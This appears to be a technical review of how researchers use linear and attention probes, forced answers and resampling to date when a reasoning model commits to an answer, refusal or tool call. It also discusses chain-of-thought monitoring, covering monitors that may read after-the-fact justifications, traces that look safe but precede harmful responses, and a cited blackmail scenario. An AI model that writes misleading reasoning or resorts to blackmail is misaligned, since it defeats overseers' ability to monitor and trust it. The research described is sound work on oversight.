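# Probe readings across a chain of thought and what they show about when a model decides

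## How a reasoning model produces an answer and what a probe reads

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its response. To find out when such a model settles on an answer, a refusal or an action, many researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the network at one point in the trace and predicts how the trace will end. Reading the probe at every token gives a curve, the probe trajectory, which researchers use to judge when the model decided. Whether the curve can show this depends on how the model produces the text and on exactly what the probe reads.

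An example from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models call tools, shows the difficulty. The open-weight model Qwen3-4B received a request to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool, set_volume, changes the playback volume. The model wrote seven sentences of reasoning that covered the request, then the available function, then the lack of anything that plays audio. The sixth sentence contained the words "I can't actually play the song". The model then politely declined the request.

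The model could have decided against a tool call at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning existed. It could also have decided around the remark that set_volume is the only function, in the sixth sentence, or at the first token of the response, where it had to begin either a tool call or a line of prose. The study's probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16 for this request. To interpret that number, and to judge whether it reflects a decision, we need to know how the model produces an answer and what the probe reads.

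### From prompt to response

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

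*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example using the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax turns logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always yields the same text.

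The random draw of each token affects when a model can be said to have decided. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled four reasoning models at temperature 0.6 on harmful and borderline requests. For some prompts, the same model refused on some runs and complied on others. The network's internal state at the end of such a prompt can't contain the outcome, because the outcome depends on draws that haven't happened yet. A probe could find at most a leaning there. At temperature zero, the prompt fixes every later token, so in a trivial sense the model has "decided" everything before it writes a word, even if it still has a page of arithmetic to do. A useful definition of deciding therefore has to require more than the prompt fixing the output.

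A chat model without reasoning starts its response right after the prompt, so, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, it must decide whether to refuse before the first response token. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, enclosed in special markers, one sampled token at a time, just as it generates the response. It could decide whether to refuse at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the trace, or at the transition from trace to response.

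### Layers and hidden states

Between reading a token and scoring the next one, the network passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a stack of layers. The vector starts as a fixed entry for that token plus, in many designs, a code for its position. Each layer then adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, while the feed-forward update works on each token's vector alone. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the network as the same vector in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but comes out as two very different vectors. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into the logits for the next token.

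A probe takes as input a hidden state, which is the vector that a given layer produces at a given token. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed two models in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, one with hidden states of 2,560 numbers and the other with hidden states of 4,096. Every layer produces a hidden state at every token, so a trace of a thousand tokens produces tens of thousands of them.

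An attention mask in these models stops each token from drawing on any later token. The outputs for positions 1 to t therefore depend only on the inputs at positions 1 to t (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). This is true of every layer, so the hidden state at token t depends only on the prompt and the trace up to t.

Later text cannot affect the hidden state at an earlier token, which makes it possible to date a decision. If a probe at token 40 predicts an ending at token 400 better than chance, the basis for the prediction was already present at token 40. For the same reason, researchers can let the model finish, run the completed text through the network once, and collect the hidden states the model had at each token as it wrote. Esakkiraja and colleagues use this method.

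The hidden state is a function of the text so far, so anyone with that text and the model's weights can recompute it, and it contains no information beyond what they jointly determine. A probe can still reveal something the network has computed from the words that does not appear in the words themselves. To show this, a researcher needs to compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier that uses only the words available at the same point. A probe that merely matches the baseline may be detecting only the topic of the prompt.

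### The probe and its scores

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state h, collected in a vector w, and a single offset b:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect many finished traces, take a hidden state from each, and label it by how the trace ended, for example 1 for a tool call and 0 for none. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until p is high for states labeled 1 and low for states labeled 0. If the probe is used to study decisions, the label must record what the model did in the end, which may differ from what it should have done. A probe that reads the hidden state at one token gives a single-token readout, while other designs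 pool the hidden states of all the tokens so far.

Suppose, for simplicity, that hidden states had three numbers, and that training gave w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.2. A hidden state of (−0.5, 1.1, 0.5) scores −1.0 − 1.1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = −1.65, and the sigmoid of −1.65 gives p = 0.16. Later in the trace the state might be (−1.5, 1.4, 0.4), which scores −4.0 and lowers p to 0.02. These two readings are two points on a probe trajectory. The sigmoid flattens towards both ends, so the same change in score changes p less when p is near 0 or 1. Going from a score of 0 to 2 raises p from 0.50 to 0.88, while going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02.

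In the song example, the probe's reading of 0.16 reflects how closely the hidden state resembled states from other traces. It fell on the "no tool" side of the boundary the probe had learned from those traces. If the probe is well calibrated, about 16 in 100 states with that reading belong to traces that end in a tool call. Calibration needs a separate check because the usual measures of a probe's quality don't test it.

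One of those measures is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Another is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the probe classifies correctly at a set threshold, usually 0.5.

In an invented example of ten traces, two ended in a tool call, and the probe gave them scores of 0.70 and 0.40. The other eight did not, and their scores were 0.55, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.16, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. There are sixteen ways to pair a tool-call trace with one of the others, and the tool-call trace has the higher score in fifteen of them (the exception is 0.40 against 0.55), so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies one of the two positives and seven of the eight negatives correctly, for a balanced accuracy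 of 0.69 and a plain accuracy of 0.8. A rule that always answers "no tool" has the same plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would raise the probe's balanced accuracy to 0.94 without changing the probe.

Both measures compare different traces at the same position. A claim about when a model decides concerns how a single trace changes over time, which neither measure tracks.

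### Three meanings of "decided"

The question of when a model decided combines three questions: when a probe can read the outcome from the hidden states, when the outcome can no longer change, and when the model states it in the text. Each is measured differently, and the three points can be far apart in the chain of thought.

A probe measures only readability, and even those results vary a great deal. For tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues got an AUROC above 0.90 before the first token of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that may act or abstain, reported only 0.64 to 0.68 at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, statistically no better than a text baseline of 0.631. The figure rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning. By then the model has written out its explanation, and *Why2Speak* warns that the hidden state may hold information copied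 from it.

A probe's ability to read an answer also doesn't show that the model has settled on it. Han and colleagues gave models a synthetic puzzle with several named candidates and asked for a written rationale. Their probe picked the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.182, about chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the concluding part of the text. One token before, its accuracy was 0.857. A probe that improves this late may be reading the word the model is about to produce, which the model has to prepare whether or not it has decided anything.

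Testing whether an answer is fixed requires an experiment on the model's behaviour. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Confidence typically jumped within a single sentence, which they call the "commitment boundary", and the forced answer then stayed the same. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. These figures exclude questions that the models could already answer correctly without reasoning.

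Saying that an answer "can no longer change" also requires specifying what might change it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the text after the boundary while keeping the rest of the trace. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when a fifth of those numbers were altered, and in 72% when half were. The answer was stable when the model continued undisturbed, but altering the later text made it noticeably less so.

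The point at which a model states its answer is the easiest to locate, since anyone can read the trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Reasoning Theater* by showing partial traces to a second language model and asking which multiple-choice option the reasoning had arrived at, with "N/A" allowed. On questions that mostly test recall, a probe could identify the final answer far earlier than this monitor could. On hard graduate-level science questions, the gap was much smaller, and both the probe and the monitor improved over the course of the trace.

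An outcome does not always become readable first, then fixed, then stated. Halfway through a long multiplication, for example, a competent model may be almost certain to reach the right product, so the outcome is practically fixed, but no probe can read the product if the network has not computed it. In the song example, the model states the outcome by the sixth sentence at the latest. Finding when the outcome became fixed would require restarting the model many times from the end of each sentence and counting how often a tool call follows.

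### Why the timing matters

People read reasoning traces to find out why a model did what it did, and some safety proposals rely on a monitor that scans traces for bad intentions or faulty logic. Both uses assume that the written reasons influenced the outcome. If the outcome was fixed before the reasoning began, those reasons may not have produced it, and a monitor could be reading a justification composed afterwards. Training does not guarantee an accurate trace, because the reasoning stage that Jurafsky and Martin describe uses problems with a clear right answer, and a model can solve them without accurately describing how. Boppana and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are at most indirectly optimized to communicate well.

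The written reasons can still be true if the model decided early. In the song example, the stated reason is that no tool plays audio, a fact that was in the prompt. The model could have used that fact to decide before writing, then produced seven sentences that correctly explain the decision but had no effect on it. Timing alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the model decided for a different reason and the text conceals it.

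## Training a probe and reading it at every token

Before examining a probe trajectory, researchers have to choose a label, a set of traces and a layer, decide how to combine readings from different tokens, and align traces of different lengths. Any of these choices can change when the model appears to decide. Changing only how the readings are combined can shift that point by hundreds of tokens.

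### Choosing the label

Researchers usually label every hidden state in a trace with how the trace ended, so the probe learns to predict the ending from any point in it.

A label can also describe the current state of the reasoning and change in the middle of a trace. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model combines six numbers to reach a target and writes BACK when it abandons a line of search. Their reachability label records whether the current numbers can still produce the target without backing up, and their final-outcome label records whether the finished trace gives a correct expression. In a trace that enters a dead end, backs out and then succeeds, reachability goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, while the final-outcome label stays at 1. The two labels also correspond to different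 directions in the hidden states, with an angle of around 60 degrees between them even in the parts of the network where they were most closely aligned.

Han and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on two different labels, using the token just before a rationale first named a wrong candidate, when the right one had not yet appeared. On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Both could be called "the answer probe", but they will give very different trajectories on the same trace.

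The label can even be a moment in the trace. Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to locate the commitment boundary, then trained probes to detect it from the hidden states. Accuracy averaged over sentences doesn't show whether a probe finds the boundary, so they scored the probes by how often they fired before it and how often they never fired.

Finally, some researchers train a probe to detect a concept instead of predict a behaviour. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) took conversations from existing safety datasets, put them into a fixed template ending in "The above content is", and reused the datasets' harmfulness labels. This takes little compute, since the model under study doesn't have to generate anything. But the probe learns to recognise harmful text, and researchers can only find out whether that predicts what the model will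 do by testing the probe on the model's own traces.

### Collecting traces and choosing layers

To get labels based on behaviour, researchers have to run the model many times and grade the results. Chrabąszcz and colleagues graded responses with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. The mix of prompts also matters, because if every harmful response in the training set follows an openly harmful request, a probe can do well just by recognising the request.

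Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe their template data as nearly as good as the model's own traces. That holds for five of their seven models, where the two kinds of training data gave AUROCs within about 3 points of each other (on a scale of 100). For the two Gemma-4 models, training on the model's own traces gave AUROCs 10 and 12 points higher than training on template data.

How well a probe works can depend on which layer it reads. In a 32-layer model, Chrabąszcz and colleagues got an AUROC of 62 from the first layer, 95 from layers about a third of the way up, and 88 from the last. Han and colleagues could not read the next candidate at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-4B, but at layer 20 their probe was right 91% of the time.

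One common solution is to train a probe on every layer and report the best one, as Boppana and colleagues did. If researchers choose the best probe using the same questions they report results on, its score includes some luck. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead trained probes on 12 or 14 layers together and combined their scores with learned weights. For Qwen3-8B, this took 1.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 44.8 hours for a sweep of all 36 layers.

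A flat trajectory can also come from a badly trained probe. When Boppana and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.001 to 0.00001, their probe's accuracy fell from its best to chance, even though the hidden states were the same. They also trained a probe on random labels to check for the opposite error, where a probe is powerful enough to work out answers by itself. That probe's accuracy stayed near chance.

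### One probe per position or one for all

A researcher can train a separate probe at each position in the trace. *Why2Speak* does this at four points, and Nwadike and colleagues train one for each type of token in their puzzle, such as the operator or the result of a calculation. Some studies of tool calls use the same design. Separate probes can pick up information even if the model represents it differently early and late in the trace, so they are useful for measuring how much a linear readout can recover at each stage.

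Separate probes for each position are less suited to following a single trace. Each probe has its own weights and offset, so a reading of 0.4 from one and 0.7 from the next may reflect a difference between the probes rather than a change along the trace. Each probe also has only one hidden state per trace to learn from, and *Why2Speak* had only 196 cases in all.

The alternative is to train one probe for all positions. Its readings share a scale, so they can be compared across tokens as a trajectory, but they depend on where the training states came from. If the probe is trained only at the last token of finished traces, its training data includes no states from the middle of a calculation. It still outputs a value for those states, but the value may be unreliable.

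Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on random prefixes. They cut each trace at a random point, gave the probe everything up to the cut, and used the model's final answer as the label. Over many traces, the probe had to predict that answer from short, medium and long prefixes.

This also gives the output a clearer meaning. An ideal probe trained this way would output the share of traces with similar prefixes that end in a given outcome. Suppose 30% of all traces end in a tool call and the early hidden states carry no information about which ones do. The probe's best early output is then always 0.3. A flat stretch at 0.3 means the probe hasn't detected anything about the outcome yet, rather than that the model mildly prefers not to use the tool. A probe trained only on complete traces has no such baseline at early tokens.

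### Formulas for the readout

Let s_i = w·h_i be the score of token i, before the offset b and the sigmoid. A single-token readout at token t uses only the latest score:

p_t = sigmoid(s_t + b)

A running mean averages all the scores so far:

p_t = sigmoid((s_1 + … + s_t)/t + b)

A cumulative maximum keeps the highest score so far:

p_t = sigmoid(max(s_1, …, s_t) + b)

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token and then averages the scores, so the token scores can also be shown as a heat map over the text.

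An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It has two trained vectors, q for the weights and v for the content:

a_i = exp(q·h_i)

A_t = (a_1(v·h_1) + … + a_t(v·h_t)) / (a_1 + … + a_t)

p_t = sigmoid(A_t + b)

If q is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the attention probe becomes a running mean. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a description of the method with code, adds a learned term that makes the weight depend on position. When that term favours later tokens strongly enough, nearly all the weight falls on the latest one, giving a single-token readout. The probe can also have several heads, each with its own q and v, and it adds their outputs together.

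Reading an attention probe at every token does not require starting again each time. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, derive an update from the previous value:

A_(t+1) = A_t + β(v·h_(t+1) − A_t), where β = a_(t+1) / (a_1 + … + a_(t+1))

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. For a running mean, β is 1/(t+1), so it shrinks with each new token. An attention probe can give a late token a large share if q·h is high for that token.

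Other designs are compromises between these. A moving average gives the latest score a fixed weight, such as half, so older scores soon count for little. The softmax probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) weights each token by its own score, so its result falls between the mean and the maximum. Kramár and colleagues also average the scores within a window of ten tokens and take the highest average.

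No type of probe is best in every setting. In EleutherAI's tests on two small Gemma models, mean probes did better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while those with one head had mixed results. Boppana and colleagues found that attention probes worked for reading answers from long traces where single-token linear probes failed.

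### How pooling distorts a step

Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens and the score is −4 for the first 500 and +4 for the rest, with b = 0. The change is instantaneous and its date is known. The readouts give these probabilities:

| Readout | Token 500 | Token 501 | Token 600 | Token 750 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Running mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
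| Cumulative maximum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cumulative maximum, step from +4 to −4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For t above 500, the mean score over the first t tokens is −4 + 8(t − 500)/t. It rises slowly through the second half of the trace and ends at 0, after climbing half the height of the step. Dating the decision to when the mean reaches 0, a probability of 0.5, would place it 500 tokens late, and the curve's shape would make the decision look gradual.

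When a reading changes in a single step, its running mean reaches half the step's height at twice the token position of the step. For a step at token 50, that is token 100, so the rise still looks fairly sharp on a plot of the whole trace. Early decisions therefore look abrupt and late ones look gradual, even if the underlying changes are equally fast. Including the prompt in the average makes the lag worse. With a 500-token prompt that also scores −4, the curve in this example would end at only a third of the step's height.

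A cumulative maximum rises immediately when the probe score reaches a new high but never falls, so it stays high even if a model considers a harmful plan and then drops it.

A running maximum can also make pure noise look like an early decision. Suppose the scores are independent from token to token and have no trend. The maximum changes only when a token sets a new record, and token i is the highest of the first i with probability 1/i. The expected number of records in 1,000 tokens is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, and just over 4 of those fall in the first 31 tokens. If the noise follows a normal distribution, nearly two thirds of the curve's expected rise also occurs in those 31 tokens. After that, the curve is flat for long stretches, much like the curve of a model that settled early. Real scores are correlated between neighbouring tokens, which changes the counts, but the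 curve still tends to flatten.

An attention readout can jump because of a single token. Suppose 499 tokens each have weight 1 and content −4, and token 500 has content +4 and q·h = 7, for a weight of about 1,097. Token 500 then has 69% of the total weight and moves A from −4 to 1.5, so p jumps from 0.02 to 0.82. If the next 500 tokens all have weight 1 and content −4, p falls slowly to only 0.55, even though 999 of the 1,000 tokens have the same weight and content. To tell whether a jump reflects a lasting change, a researcher has to look at the weights and the content separately.

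Kramár and colleagues found problems with both averaging and maximising when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts and tested on prompts padded with code, some close to a million tokens long. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in the long prompts because the request was a small part of the average. A probe that took the maximum in each of 20 heads missed none, but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate to 1.3%, which again shows how important it is to train at the lengths where the probe will be used.

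### Putting traces on one time axis

Traces differ in length, so researchers need a common axis to average or compare them. They usually express position as a percentage of the trace. Boppana and colleagues, for instance, group positions into bins of 5%.

Averaging probe readings by percentage of the trace can blur an event that happens at a fixed token. A quarter of the maths traces in Chrabąszcz and colleagues had fewer than about 415 tokens, half had fewer than 799, and a quarter had more than 2,572. If the model decided at token 200 every time, the decision would fall at 48% of a 415-token trace, 25% of a 799-token trace and 8% of a 2,572-token trace. The average curve would then rise slowly across nearly half the axis. *Why2Speak* gives the same warning about its own four positions. A token's percentage is also unknown until the trace ends, so a monitor that has to act during generation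 can't use it.

Counting tokens from the start of the trace avoids both problems, but short traces drop out as the count rises. The later part of the curve then describes only long traces, which may come from harder questions. Nwadike and colleagues faced a related problem on a normalised axis, because traces with many BACK moves contributed more positions. They repeated the analysis using only traces with at most eight BACK moves and got nearly the same rising curve.

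Researchers can also align traces by an event in the text, as Han and colleagues did with the first mention of the answer in the conclusion. When they read their final-answer probe at fixed fractions of the rationale, its accuracy was at chance until the midpoint and 57% just before the answer line. When they aligned traces to the first mention, accuracy rose much more sharply, from 39% four tokens before the mention to a peak one token before it, and was back at 39% two tokens after it. Plotting accuracy by percentage of the rationale hides that fall, which is hard to reconcile with the probe reading a settled decision.

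The spacing of the readings also limits how precisely a decision can be timed. Scalena and colleagues read their probe at the last token of each reasoning step, the same points where they cut the trace to force an answer. A change partway through a step would appear only at its end.

### A large test on harmfulness and maths errors

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used trajectories to predict whether a response would be harmful and whether a maths answer would be wrong. They studied seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models.

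Their main probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network with 256 outputs and keeps each output's highest value so far. A linear layer then turns these maxima into a score. Because the layer's weights can be negative, the score can fall when an output reaches a new high, which avoids the worst fault of a simple cumulative maximum. But each maximum can still only rise. If the outputs were pure noise, about 26 of the 256 maxima would change at token 10, while by token 1,000 only about one token in four would change any of them. So when a trajectory settles down over time, the probe's design is part of the reason.

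Single-token readings were unstable, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the mean AUROC for harmfulness was 72.0 for single-token probes, 91.3 for mean-pooled probes and 92.5 for max-pooled probes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that a single-token readout doesn't give a usable trajectory.

That conclusion is too broad. The single-token probes were trained only on final tokens and then read at every token, so some of the jumpiness may come from applying them to states unlike those in training. The training text also mattered. When the probes were trained on the models' own traces, the single-token average rose to 85.5, against 96.0 for max pooling, and the gap shrank from about 20 points to about 10. The single-token and mean-pooled probes were also simpler statistical classifiers, while the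 max-pooled probes had 46 to 86 million parameters, so the 1.1-point difference between mean and max pooling is weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

A rounding error led Chrabąszcz and colleagues to report in an earlier abstract that mean pooling was close to random. Their classifier compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1, but they had stored them in a format whose neighbouring values at that size are 8 or more apart. Higher precision fixed the problem and left the max-pooled results unchanged.

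The researchers next tested whether the shape of a trajectory adds information beyond its last value. They computed 55 features in six groups and gave them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overall statistics | Mean, maximum, variance, last value |
| Shape and trend | Slope, curvature, largest fall from a peak |
| Thirds of the trace | Average in each third, change between thirds |
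| Start of reasoning | Jump between the last prompt token and the first trace token |
| Signal processing | Number of peaks, time spent above 0.7, how often the curve crosses its mean |
| Landmarks | Position of the highest value, ratio of trace to prompt averages |

They compared this trajectory classifier with the static probe, the max-pooled probe read once at the end of the trace. For harmfulness, they tested 112 settings, covering every combination of four training datasets, four test datasets and seven models. In the 34 settings where the static probe scored below 70, the trajectory classifier always did better, by 21.7 points on average. In the 29 settings between 70 and 80, it gained 6.8 points. In the 49 settings at 80 or above, the average gain was zero, with 17 significant improvements and 14 significant losses.

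Some of the large gain has little to do with the trajectory's shape. On one dataset the static probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 30.7, so it usually ranked harmless responses above harmful ones. Reversing its output would have given 69.3. The trajectory classifier scored 80.2, a gain of 49.5 points over the original probe but only about 11 over the reversed one. The classifier was also trained on labels of the model's actual behaviour, while the static probe was trained only on the template labels. A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the same behaviour labels using only the last value of each trajectory.

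A standard public set of time-series features did about as well as the 55 hand-designed shape features. The most important features differed by task, with no overlap between the two top-ten lists. For harmfulness, they described where the curve ended up, and for maths errors, they described how much it fluctuated.

Maths was harder overall. When the researchers held out one type of competition problem at a time, trajectories added 6.3 points on average and helped in 38 of 49 cases, but only 8 of the 49 differences were significant after correcting for multiple tests. Trajectories brought no gain for the Llama and Qwen models in transfer between the two maths datasets.

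How much of the trace each task needs depends on the axis:

| Part of trace used | Harmfulness AUROC | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| First 50% | 93.1 | 83.0 |
| All | 94.4 | 84.2 |
| First 50 tokens | 88.8 | 77.7 |
| First 1,000 tokens | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| First 4,000 tokens | 94.4 | 83.1 |

Predictions of maths errors stop improving after the first 5% of the trace, while predictions of harmfulness take longer to level off. The order reverses when position is counted in tokens, with harmfulness predictions levelling off after about 1,000 tokens and maths predictions still improving at 4,000. Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute the reversal to maths traces varying much more in length.

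Length may also help the classifier. If 5% of a trace is 129 tokens, the whole trace is about 2,600 tokens, and long traces may well contain more errors. The researchers removed the token count from the features to prevent this, but they kept both the number of peaks and the number of peaks per token. Dividing the first by the second gives the length whenever there is a peak. They point out that the static probe also gets worse when it has a fixed number of tokens, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. But the features also cover the prompt, so an early prediction of a maths error could partly reflect the difficulty of the problem, and the 5% figure is not a good estimate of when a model goes wrong.

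The most relevant cases for safety are the 508 in which the trace reads as safe but the response is harmful. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe responses, the static probe caught 38.4% of them and the trajectory classifier 42.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't claim an advantage for the trajectory classifier.

The study's stated limits are the size of the models, the restriction to two kinds of behaviour, and possible errors in the WildGuard labels. Those errors matter most for the 508 cases, because WildGuard judged both the trace and the response. In one example, a user asked for ideas for a prank call. The model planned in its trace to keep the ideas harmless, then suggested posing as a stranded hiker who needs help. WildGuard rated the trace safe and the response harmful, but the model may simply have a poor sense of what counts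 as harmless.

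## Measuring the decision without a probe

To check a probe trajectory, researchers need a measure of the decision that doesn't use hidden states. They can take a partial trace and make the model answer at once, sample many continuations and count how often each answer appears, or ask a reader whether the reasoning so far reaches an answer.

### Forced answers

A researcher can get a forced answer by cutting the trace after some step, adding the marker that ends the reasoning, and writing the beginning of an answer for the model to complete. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts the answer with the opening of a data field for multiple-choice questions, an open answer box for numbers, and the start of a tool call for tool choices. The next token is the answer, and the model's probabilities for that token show how strongly it favours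 each option.

A trace of n steps takes n + 1 short runs, including one with no reasoning. These runs take little compute compared with letting the model reason. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of forecasting questions, found that answering immediately used 50 to 70 times less compute than reasoning first. On 67% of the questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often reached by reasoning.

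The method's weakness is that the model did not choose to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested what happens without the prepared opening. They cut traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 160 points, closed the reasoning, and let the model write up to 220 more tokens. In 69% of cases it gave no final answer and tended to go back to reasoning, so there is no natural answer to compare with the forced one at those points. When it did answer, 82% of its answers matched the forced one. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models also kept reasoning in the answer section when cut off early, while gpt-oss-20b simply answered.

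Interrupting the chain can also make the answer worse. When Boppana and colleagues forced answers from small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The researchers suspect that the models relied too heavily on whatever calculation was in progress. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model that reads a completed chain tends to take the answer written in it instead of retracing the steps. A forced answer may therefore repeat the last candidate in the text.

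### Resampling

Resampling estimates the outcome probability, the chance that the model ends in a given behaviour if it continues freely from the present point. The researcher runs the model S times from the end of a given step, with its normal settings, and calculates the share of runs that end in that behaviour. This works for refusals and actions as well as answers, as long as someone can grade the endings. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 continuations per sentence in a scenario where models may resort to blackmail, and used another language model to classify the responses.

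The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/S). With S = 100 runs and a true probability p of 0.5, the error is 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirmed that the noise in real traces shrinks at this rate. The error also makes any cut-off near certainty imprecise. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, treated a model as having converged once it gave the same answer in more than 98% of resamples. With 100 runs, a point whose true probability is 0.97 would pass that test about one time in five.

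Resampling takes a lot of compute. The maths traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a continuation averages half the trace's length, 100 runs from every sentence come to about 30 million tokens for one trace. Bigelow and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 multiple-choice questions with two models. They extended a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which tracks the distribution of outcomes from token to token and looks for abrupt changes.

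Resampling at fewer points saves money but reduces accuracy most where the outcome changes quickly. When Bigelow and colleagues widened the spacing from 4 to 16 tokens, the error in the estimated distribution near such points rose from 0.067 to 0.159, and they effectively missed the change. They also pooled counts from neighbouring positions, which made 30 samples per position about as accurate as 100. But pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw counts around the largest changes, which matter most for dating a decision.

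Resampling disturbs the model very little, because the model wrote the text both before and after the cut. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences that the model would not plausibly have written at that point, such as handwritten objections to blackmail. Those insertions had effects close to zero, while sentences with similar meaning that the model generated in context changed its behaviour much more. A forced answer also opens with text that the model would probably not have written there.

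Forced answers can miss a turning point that resampling finds. Bogdan and colleagues asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. At sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. The share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answers showed no such change, because the model had only begun the conversion and could not yet give its result.

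### Asking a reader

A reader, human or model, looks at the partial trace and names the answer it has reached, if any. This needs no access to the model under study and doesn't disturb it. Each partial trace requires a separate reading, which is little work for a language model but slow for a person with 144 sentences to read.

The point at which a reader model places the decision depends heavily on its instructions. Boppana and colleagues told their reader, Gemini-2.5-Flash, not to solve the question and not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it. They told it to look for phrases such as "this is the best option" and to return "N/A" rather than guess too early. These rules are sensible, but they make the reader place the decision later, which may explain some of the gap that Boppana and colleagues found between their probe and the reader.

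Hedging can lead a reader to place the decision even later. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues often found hedging and rechecking after the forced answer had become stable. A reader who takes those sentences at face value will think the model is still undecided.

### Choosing a commitment point

Even with a complete set of forced answers, researchers have to decide which change counts as the commitment. Datta and colleagues write the answers as a trajectory, A_0, A_1, …, A_n, where A_0 is the answer before any reasoning. Their last-switch index is

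t* = the largest i for which A_i ≠ A_(i+1)

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. The final answer is in place from step t* + 1 onwards. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses a similar rule for wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint of the reasoning. That study checked only five positions, so it could place each commitment only to within a quarter of the trace.

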